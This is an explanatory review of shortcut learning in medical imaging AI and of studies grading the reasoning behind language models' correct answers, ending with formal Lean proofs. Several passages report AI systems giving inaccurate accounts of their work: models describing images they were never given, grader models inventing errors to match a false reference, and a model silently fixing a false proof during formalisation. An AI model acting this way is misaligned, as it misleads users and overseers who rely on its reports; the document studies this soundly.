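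Most of these studies report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models of the same design on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table shows the AUCs.

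| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Performance was significantly lower on outside data in three of five comparisons. The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse on the other's images, and the network trained on both did worse on images from Indiana. The other two drops, also on Indiana images, were small enough to be due to chance. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, though, so a real drop could have gone undetected.

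The last row suggests the cause. The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the combined test but much lower on either source alone. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so a model can do well on the combined test just by recognising the hospital. A program that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

Rough arithmetic reproduces that figure. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other patients came from NIH. If we pick one patient at random from each group, about 73% of the time the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other patient is from NIH, and the program ranks them correctly. About 25% of the time both come from the same hospital, which counts as half a success. The total is about 0.86.

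To test whether the networks relied on which hospital an image came from, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the combined test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
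| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, knowing which hospital an image came from didn't help, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the combined test. The more the rates differed, the better the networks did on the combined test and the worse they did in Indiana. The Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, but the gains on the combined test are clear and have no obvious source other than knowledge of the hospital.

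A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right was a strong cue, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

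Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department). The researchers learned only later that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

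The network trained on both sources had the largest fall in performance but also the highest score in Indiana. With 39 cases, that lead could be due to chance. Still, a large fall doesn't necessarily make a model the worst choice for a new hospital, because a shortcut may have inflated its internal score.

### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated these detectors. They took positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and negative images from the NIH.

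The published papers usually described how to build a model but didn't supply the trained model. The team therefore designed a representative model and audited hundreds of variations, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The results apply to this way of building a detector, and only indirectly to any particular published model.

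The models did well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. If performance means the margin over random guessing, this is like an AUC falling from 1 to 0.75. Models trained on the Spanish images also lost performance when tested on images from the first sources, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

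DeGrave and colleagues then checked other explanations. Simpler models did not generalise better. The two collections also defined a positive case differently. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To find the cues, they computed heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often left-right markers, arrows or the edges of the image. They also trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. These altered images reliably reversed the detectors' predictions.

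Finally, they edited the X-rays by hand. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million, while the reverse swap divided the positive image's odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also multiplied the odds by about 700. As with the source tag in the horse photographs, these edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, though the team edited only a few images.

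Some shortcuts also work in external validation. The difference in patients' positions appeared in both collections, and networks could also identify a patient's sex at new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model can score better by recognising men without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but it assumes that shortcuts explain the whole drop in performance, and they did not measure how much each cue contributed.

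### Surgical ink around harmless moles

Researchers can also test a suspected cue without going to another hospital. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma classifier that was trained on more than 120,000 images and could already be sold in Europe as a medical device. They photographed the same 130 moles with and without ink, then cropped the inked pictures to leave only the mole.

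| Picture | Melanomas flagged, out of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, out of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The moles were the same, so differences between patients can't explain the extra false alarms. Heatmaps also linked the false alarms to the ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the training pictures of melanomas, so the classifier learned to associate ink with melanoma.

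The AUC makes the fault look minor because it fell by less than 0.05 while false alarms more than tripled. Ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores and pushed many harmless moles over its fixed threshold, but most melanomas still scored higher than most harmless moles. The classifier also did better on the cropped pictures than on those that never had ink, so something else around the mole may have misled it, or it may work better when the mole fills the frame.

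### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

Another way to check whether a model has bad reasons for its outputs is to compare its heatmaps with what specialists mark. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven located the abnormalities significantly worse than a radiologist did. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologist on small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes.

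A model may properly use only part of what an expert marks, so a poor match between the heatmap and the expert's marks doesn't prove that the model or the heatmap is unsound. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) gives the example of an enlarged heart, which radiologists often outline in full, although a model may need only the edges to judge its size.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2023), in *Learning How to MIMIC*, compared model heatmaps with a radiologist's eye movements. Their dataset had 1,083 chest X-rays showing pneumonia, heart failure or neither, with a record of where a radiologist looked while reading each one. They standardised each heatmap to an average of zero, then scored it by its mean value at the points where the radiologist's gaze rested. A score of zero is chance, and a negative score means the heatmap was weaker than average where the radiologist looked.

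| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 75.55% | −0.86 |
| Network also trained to reproduce the gaze | 76.51% | −0.32 |
| Average of ten networks | 79.86% | −0.16 |
| Ten networks trained to have similar heatmaps | 78.94% | 0.68 |

The most accurate model still had a negative score. Only the last model had a positive score, and it classified about two fewer images correctly than the most accurate model, out of roughly 217. So models that diagnose about equally well can have very different heatmaps.

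It is less clear that the last model relied on better features. Watson and colleagues found the same pattern with SHAP as with Grad-CAM, but they acknowledge that only a causal analysis could confirm this. Training networks to have similar heatmaps might shift the highlighted areas towards the middle of the chest, where radiologists often look anyway. Gaze is also an imperfect standard, because radiologists look at many places only to rule something out.

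Researchers can test whether the heatmap or the model is at fault by altering the highlighted region and comparing the effect on the model's output with that of random alterations of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did. If the output hardly changes, the heatmap is probably misleading. If it changes greatly and the region has no medical meaning, the model is probably using a shortcut. This test is needed because heatmaps alone are unreliable evidence of shortcuts: several heatmap methods missed planted artefacts that chest X-ray models were using.

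### Signals that specialists did not know about

A model can also correctly use evidence that experts don't. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported a network that could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists knew of no reliable way to do this, so there was no expert reasoning to compare with the network's heatmaps.

Testing a model on data from a new source gives some evidence that the signal it learned is real. In 2021, Korot and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' sex from 84,743 retinal photographs in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and tested it on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, still far above guessing. At the eye hospital, it was 85.4% accurate on healthy eyes but 69.4% accurate on eyes with disease at the fovea, the small area responsible for sharp central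 vision. This suggests that the fovea carries some of the signal, although patients with foveal disease may differ in other ways, such as age.

An unfamiliar signal deserves more trust if it survives attempts to remove the alternatives:

- **Other places.** The signal should still work in hospitals with different cameras and procedures.
- **Similar patients.** It should still separate patients of the same age who used the same camera at the same clinic.
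- **Targeted edits.** Predictions should change when researchers alter the proposed anatomical feature, but not when they alter the border or the background. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends changing suspected nuisance factors while preserving the clinical content.
- **Timing.** The cue must be present when doctors need the prediction. Zech and colleagues point out that chest tubes, which treat a collapsed lung, often appear in X-rays labelled as showing one. A detector that relies on the tube could work at every hospital and still miss patients who haven't had treatment.

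A plausible biological mechanism helps too. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which networks appeared to predict from knee X-rays whether people drink beer. There is no good reason to expect knees to show this, so the researchers treated the result as a warning about shortcut learning. An implausible target like beer drinking is a useful control because predicting it successfully suggests that the images contain information about who the patients are or where they were X-rayed.

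A real signal for one task can be a shortcut in another. For example, the retina may differ between men and women, and if a disease is more common in men in the training data, a model can predict the disease from the patient's sex instead of from signs of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that sex, age and race have acted as unintended predictors in retinal images, chest X-rays, mammograms and brain scans.

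### Recent models and approved products

The three case studies are from 2018 to 2020, but recent models still encode where an image came from. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a test of 20 models trained on large collections of microscope images of tissue, using 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models' internal values grouped the patches more strongly by centre than by biological class. This alone doesn't show that a model uses the centre to make a diagnosis. But when researchers deliberately tied the centre to the label, models with more access to technical cues about the centre made more errors.

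Performance falls by widely varying amounts in new settings. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six studies and found lower performance on external data in all of them. A prostate MRI classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and another model's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. A third model, tested on older trauma patients, still detected about 85% of positive cases, but the share of negative cases it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%.

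*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) pooled studies of software for detecting bleeding in brain scans. Commercial systems detected about 8 fewer bleeds per 100 in ordinary clinical use than in controlled tests. Possible causes, according to the review, include differences in patients and scanning procedures, and poorer images in emergencies.

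Products for the same task can also differ greatly. In one comparison, seven manufacturers' systems for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays detected between 20.8% and 77.8% of cancers (Hall, *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*, 2026). The products also differed in how often they raised false alarms, so part of the range may reflect where each manufacturer set its threshold (AuntMinnie, *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*, 2026).

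Such comparisons show that hospitals cannot assume a product will perform as advertised, but they don't show which cues it uses. The problem clearly persists in research models. There is good evidence that today's approved products perform unevenly, but little evidence about shortcuts. Trials with patients are also rare. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports on an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 0.3% of the radiology tools had a registered trial.

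### How common the fault is

Case reports prove that a fault can occur, and the best also show how. They can't show how often it occurs, because researchers choose cases where they suspect a problem and are more likely to publish when they find one. DeGrave and colleagues studied data in which an image's source almost perfectly predicted its label, and Winkler and colleagues tested only one product.

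*Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (2025) cites a systematic review in which 81% of studies found lower performance on external data. That count is hard to interpret because chance alone would produce a lower score in about half the studies, even if external data were no harder on average. The paper also cites an estimate that only 6 to 13% of papers on medical imaging AI include an external test, and those papers may not be typical. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) found that researchers don't report drops in performance in a standard way, so the drops are hard to combine across studies.

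Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods. The model's AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. Counting performance drops would therefore include models that use no shortcut. It would also miss any model whose shortcut works everywhere, such as one that relies on chest tubes.

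A better estimate would come from choosing models at random, checking each for the same cues and publishing the results even when no cues are found. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) did something similar with datasets, though it did not choose them at random. The researchers trained networks to detect differences in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative COVID-19 X-rays. They found both shortcuts in a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or differences in patients' positions.

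## Grading the reasoning behind correct written answers

Language models can write out their reasoning, so researchers can check the reasons a model gives without interpreting a heatmap. They collect written solutions, keep the ones with the right answer, and ask experts or another model to look for errors in the steps. They then calculate the share of right answers that came with flawed reasoning. This method tests whether the written steps, often called a trace, support the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model actually used them.

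The share of right answers that have flawed reasoning is easy to confuse with the share of flawed reasoning traces that reach the right answer. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied texts, reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer. The share of right answers with such a flaw could be different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 40 flawed traces and 55 of 60 sound traces reach the right answer. Then only 20 of the 75 right answers (27%) have a flaw, even though half of the flawed traces reach the right answer.

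*GRACE* also describes two different ways a model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. Sometimes a model ignored the text and used a memorised fact that happened to agree with the answer key. At other times it made a mistake, noticed it and corrected it. A grader who looks for any false step will count both as flawed, although people who reason carefully also make and correct mistakes.

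### Flaws behind a physician-level score

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, tested GPT-4V on 207 questions from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each question shows a medical image and offers five possible answers. GPT-4V got 81.6% right, and physicians without reference materials got 77.8%, a difference that chance could explain. With reference materials, the physicians got 95.2%.

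The researchers asked GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each covering one specialty, graded these three parts with the journal's explanation for reference. About 60 of the 169 correct answers (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. Some answers had flaws in more than one part.

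Many of these flaws were probably mild. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis from several pieces of evidence, but did not recognise that two skin lesions seen at different angles had the same cause. Graders could also mark a part as "partially correct", and the guidelines reserved "incorrect" for reasoning that led to a wrong conclusion. Most of the reasoning flaws behind right answers must therefore have been graded "partially correct", which covers skipped steps and minor logical errors.

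But the graders may have missed some flaws. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4V's answers (a rank correlation of 0.917). For 34 questions in internal medicine, Jin and colleagues also compared two physicians' grades using kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for the reasoning but only 0.47 for the image description, where most of the flaws were. Nobody graded the physicians' own reasoning, so the study can't show whether the reasoning behind GPT-4V's correct answers was worse than the reasoning behind theirs.

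### Right answers without the image

A flawed description matters more if the model could have chosen the answer without using the image than if it interpreted the image correctly but described it badly. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could answer without images by removing them from questions published by the same journal. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6%, so the text alone was enough for most of its score.

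For some of those questions, the written case history alone is enough for a diagnosis, so the researchers picked 175 that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often refused to answer, which is the better response when the evidence is missing.

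The answer options were the main clue. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image dropped to 20.0%, the same as guessing. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy to 90.9%, since the irrelevant options were easy to rule out. GPT-5 therefore used the images when it had them, but it could also exploit familiar sets of options. The researchers also read the models' explanations and found correct answers accompanied by descriptions of images the model had never received.

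*MIRAGE* (2026) found a similar pattern more widely. For every model and benchmark tested, accuracy without the images was higher than the additional accuracy the model gained from seeing them. That comparison favors the text-only score, because the score includes lucky guesses. More importantly here, *MIRAGE* observed that a trace can be fluent, coherent and apparently based on an image when the model was given no image. A grader who checks only whether a description fits the diagnosis will pass such a trace.

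Some newer models describe images better. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, radiologists rated the findings that several late-2025 models reported. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro few unfavourable ratings, and its successes seem to depend on the image more than its rivals' do. Seeing the images gave GPT-5.1 no statistically significant benefit and the Claude models only a modest one. Two years earlier, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision had scored 45% on this examination, and the images had not helped it.

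Other medical studies report very different error rates:

- **Heart attacks.** In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians graded explanations of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They judged 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37 explanations and 23 of GPT-4o's 40 completely incorrect. These included explanations of wrong answers.
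- **Rheumatoid arthritis.** *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, describes a model that diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, although about 68% of its traces contained a clinically incorrect step. Even if all the wrong diagnoses had flawed traces, at least 63 of every 95 right ones (66%) did too.
- **Step-by-step diagnosis.** *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 graded traces, right and wrong answers together. The rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst. Common errors included settling on a diagnosis too early and clinging to a first impression.
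- **Judging research papers.** In *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, four models answered 11 standard questions about the design of each of ten medical studies. The answer and the reasoning were both right in 72.95% of cases, and only the answer was right in 2.95%. About 4% of right answers therefore had wrong reasoning.

These rates don't form a trend over time. The tasks range from reading a heart trace to finding a sentence in a paper, and the graders looked for different things. A physician who checks every step for clinical accuracy will find more flaws than one who looks for known biases.

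### Why guessable answers hide bad reasoning

The form of the question matters too, because a model can sometimes guess the right answer even when its reasoning doesn't support it. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) had Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, write solutions to yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require combining several facts. GPT-4 then judged whether the facts in each solution were true and the steps followed. Llama-2 reached the right answer in 59% of its solutions, but only 19% of those correct solutions had a valid rationale.

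A model that guessed at random would get half of the questions right. The two percentages mean that about 11% of all solutions combined a right answer with valid reasoning. If the model had guessed in all the other cases, its total score would have been about 56%, close to the 59% it achieved. The low share of valid rationales therefore mostly shows that this model could hardly do the task, which its near-chance accuracy already suggested.

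GPT-4 was a reasonably reliable grader. Kawabata and Sugawara gave it the relevant facts for each question and checked 100 of its verdicts by hand, finding agreement with a kappa of 0.62. If GPT-4 and the human checkers each rejected about 80% of the rationales, they agreed on about 88 of the 100. In a separate sample of 100 StrategyQA rationales that GPT-4 had rejected, the researchers found errors in all but 3. The most common problem, found in 46 of the 100, was faulty logic without any factual error, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the preceding steps.

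They also argue that flawed reasoning rarely produces the right answer in tasks with arithmetic, so the final answer there is a fairly good sign of the steps behind it. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports quite different results from 10,734 traces. The traces came from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answering science questions (ARC), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). The table gives the share of right answers that Advani classifies as having flawed reasoning.

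| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (ARC) | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Several articles (HotpotQA) | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

To get these figures, three language models graded every step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). A trace's score is the average over its steps, and a trace counts as flawed if it scores below 0.8. This rule treats short and long traces differently:

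- Two steps, one correct and one partly flawed: (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so the trace is flawed.
- Four steps, one of them wrong: 3/4 = 0.75, so the trace is flawed.
- Five steps, one of them wrong: 4/5 = 0.80, so the trace passes.
- Ten steps, two of them wrong: 8/10 = 0.80, so the trace passes.

The last trace passes even if the whole answer depends on one of its two wrong steps. Advani acknowledges that an average can miss such failures. The paper says the threshold best balances catching flawed traces and avoiding false alarms, but its main text describes no human grading of whole traces, which would be needed to measure either. It also suggests that Qwen's rate is high because its traces are longer and so have more room for errors, but a longer trace has a lower average only if a larger share of its steps is faulty.

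The kappa of 0.657 in this study measures how well the three graders agreed on 500 steps, so it can't detect mistakes that all three made. The 50 to 69% range also doesn't describe ordinary use of the models, because the traces came from four kinds of prompt. Two of these included instructions to criticise or verify the model's own work, which often lowered the scores.

The finding that more than half of the right answers in school mathematics had flawed traces is the hardest to accept at face value. In Advani's example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. It used the wrong multiplier, but the answer is right because it also got the product wrong (80 × 0.2 is 16). Errors rarely cancel like this, and a model can't easily guess a numerical answer, so many of the reported flaws probably either didn't affect the calculation or were grading mistakes.

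### Errors that the answer does not depend on

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities for much stronger models. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in about three quarters of the 237 solutions. Separately, two language models debated every solution, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

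Of the 154 right answers, 24 (15.6%) had an error in the trace. The researchers then asked what role each error played in the solution.

| Where the error was | Traces | Flagged by graders without the answer | Flagged by graders with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an approach the model dropped or a step it later repaired | 8 | 45% | 36% |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 | 45% | 38% |
| In a calculation, without changing the answer | 7 | 57% | 55% |
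| In the argument for the answer | 2 | 88% | 56% |

Only two of the 154 right answers (1.3%) lacked a valid argument. One question asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a group of the instrument's parameters, and whether the last one in the group goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The last parameter was a resonance frequency, which also goes down, but because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a series lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of them were identical, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

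The share of right answers with wrong reasons is 15.6% if any false statement counts, or 1.3% if only those the answer depends on count. The lower figure is based on just two cases, so it is very uncertain. But counting only the false statements that the answer depends on would probably lower the percentages in other studies too. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a reasoning trace depend on one another, found that models don't use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer.

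*Reasoning Jury* (2026) grades reasoning separately from answers. A panel of models looked for defects in solutions by nemotron-3-super to AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. The model got 80% of the answers right. Solutions with right answers had an average of 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, while those with wrong answers had 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. At most 17% of the solutions with right answers therefore had a fatal defect, and fewer if some had more than one. Fatal defects were about 14 times as common in solutions with wrong answers, so whether an answer was right was informative about the reasoning, though not conclusive.

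### How far to trust the graders

The last two columns of the table come from the main experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, which tested eight language models of varying strength as graders. The models looked for errors in the traces, first without the reference answer and then with it. The prompt described that answer as correct and warned that a right answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

Giving the graders the reference answer raised their balanced accuracy from 64% to 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed traces they flagged and the share of sound traces they passed. But nearly all of the extra errors they caught were in traces with wrong answers. They flagged 52% of the errors behind right answers without the reference and 44% with it, a drop that could be due to chance. A program that only compared final answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 89% on these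 traces without catching any error behind a right answer.

The researchers then left the traces unchanged and gave seven of the graders false reference answers. When the false reference matched a trace's wrong conclusion, the graders flagged the trace 66 percentage points less often than with the true reference. They also did worse than with no reference. In 177 cases, a grader had located the exact error without a reference answer, but in 98 of those (55%) it passed the trace when given a false reference that matched the trace's conclusion. The strongest graders were misled as easily as the others.

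Conversely, the graders flagged a sound trace 58 points more often when the false reference contradicted it. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they marked a step in the middle of the argument as wrong, inventing an error to explain the disagreement.

These results suggest that automatic graders given only the correct answer will miss many flaws in the reasoning behind right answers. Better information may help. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* gave its grader a rationale written by an expert and compared the grader's verdicts with those of experts. Precision averaged 0.849 and recall 0.839, so the experts agreed with about 85% of the grader's passes, and the grader passed about 84% of what the experts passed. One of the grader's mistakes was to give credit for a tentative line of reasoning that the model later rejected.

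Even a fairly good grader can badly distort the share if true flaws are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of right answers have flawed reasoning, and that a grader flags 80% of those and 15% of the sound ones. It flags 8 + 13.5 = 21.5 of every 100 right answers, more than twice the true number. If the two rates are known, we can correct for them:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

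Here that gives (0.215 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15) = 0.10. But the rates have to come from human grading of the same kind of trace, and many studies have no human grading. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, for example, used two Claude models to grade the explanations behind GPT-5.2's right answers on Spanish medical examinations. The kappa between the two models was only 0.42 on whether an explanation was faithful, and no clinician checked either model's grades.

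Human graders are an imperfect standard. In the physics study, the physicists and the debating models agreed 79% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but when both found an error, they named the same step only 51% of the time. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 traces that reached the right answer but contained errors.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these studies first sort answers into right and wrong using an answer key, which can itself be mistaken. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that reasoned correctly would lose marks on such a question, and a grader given the wrong reference answer might well report an error in the model's reasoning that isn't there.

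*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, on 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. Each would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access and calculation tools, the model got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. The researchers at first thought it had made errors in several other problems, but when they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's.

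They re-examined these problems because the model's answers differed from the key, so nobody would have noticed if the model and an expert had made the same mistake. This probably did not happen often, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, and different mistakes usually lead to different numbers.

Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so the 98% score doesn't directly show how often the reasoning was sound. But these problems are much harder to answer correctly by luck than yes-or-no questions. When the solution was a formula, the researchers supplied values for its variables and asked for the resulting number. One problem concerned a black hole in four dimensions, and a published paper treats the same setup in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's formulas without adapting them to four dimensions and got wrong answers. In tasks like this, an error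 in the main argument usually changes the result.

A model could still make harmless errors in its reasoning, as in the physics traces from Humanity's Last Exam, or reach the right number by an unjustified shortcut. The shortcut may not matter to a physicist who needs only the number, but it does to a mathematician, whose result is the argument itself.

### From final answers to checked proofs

Mathematics once had some of the widest gaps between how often models' answers were correct and how often their reasoning was. In 2024, experts marked the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems for the ProcessBench collection. Right answers with a wrong step were much more common on competition problems than on school ones. In 2025, the IneqMath benchmark graded solutions to inequality problems by their final answers and then by every step as well, which lowered models' scores by up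 to 65.5 percentage points. That spring, Petrov and colleagues had human judges grade models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where an answer without an argument receives almost no marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about a quarter of the marks, and every other model they reported on received less than 5%.

Those scores are now out of date. As Chandra and colleagues note, AI agents have since solved important open problems in mathematics. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time even if the flow starts out smooth. OpenAI's proof shows that they can, and it exists both as a paper for human readers and as a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

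A Lean proof begins with an exact statement of the theorem. Every later step has to follow from the axioms or from something already proved, and a small program checks this mechanically and rejects the proof if any step fails. A complete proof must not add its own axioms or contain the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap. When the output is itself such a proof, accuracy and correct reasons largely coincide, because the right answer is an argument in which every step holds, which rules out lucky guesses and errors that happen to cancel.

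People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they intended, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The guarantee also covers only the formal argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the guarantee may not extend to the written proof that the formal argument is supposed to represent.

Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative when x is at least −1. When asked to write the false proof in Lean, the model silently corrected the factorisation and returned a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that Lean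 had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

This outcome follows from how the translation works. The model drafts a formal proof using the written one as a guide, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the two arguments. If the written proof contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from that proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also found differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a solution by the size of the input and its derivatives, which measure how sharply the input varies. To bound the solution itself, the paper uses derivatives up to the fourth order, but the closest statement in the Lean code needs the fifth. The Lean version is weaker because it requires more information about the input to reach the same conclusion.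 Elsewhere, the Lean proof replaces an estimate of the fluid's pressure with a different one, derived by a different method.

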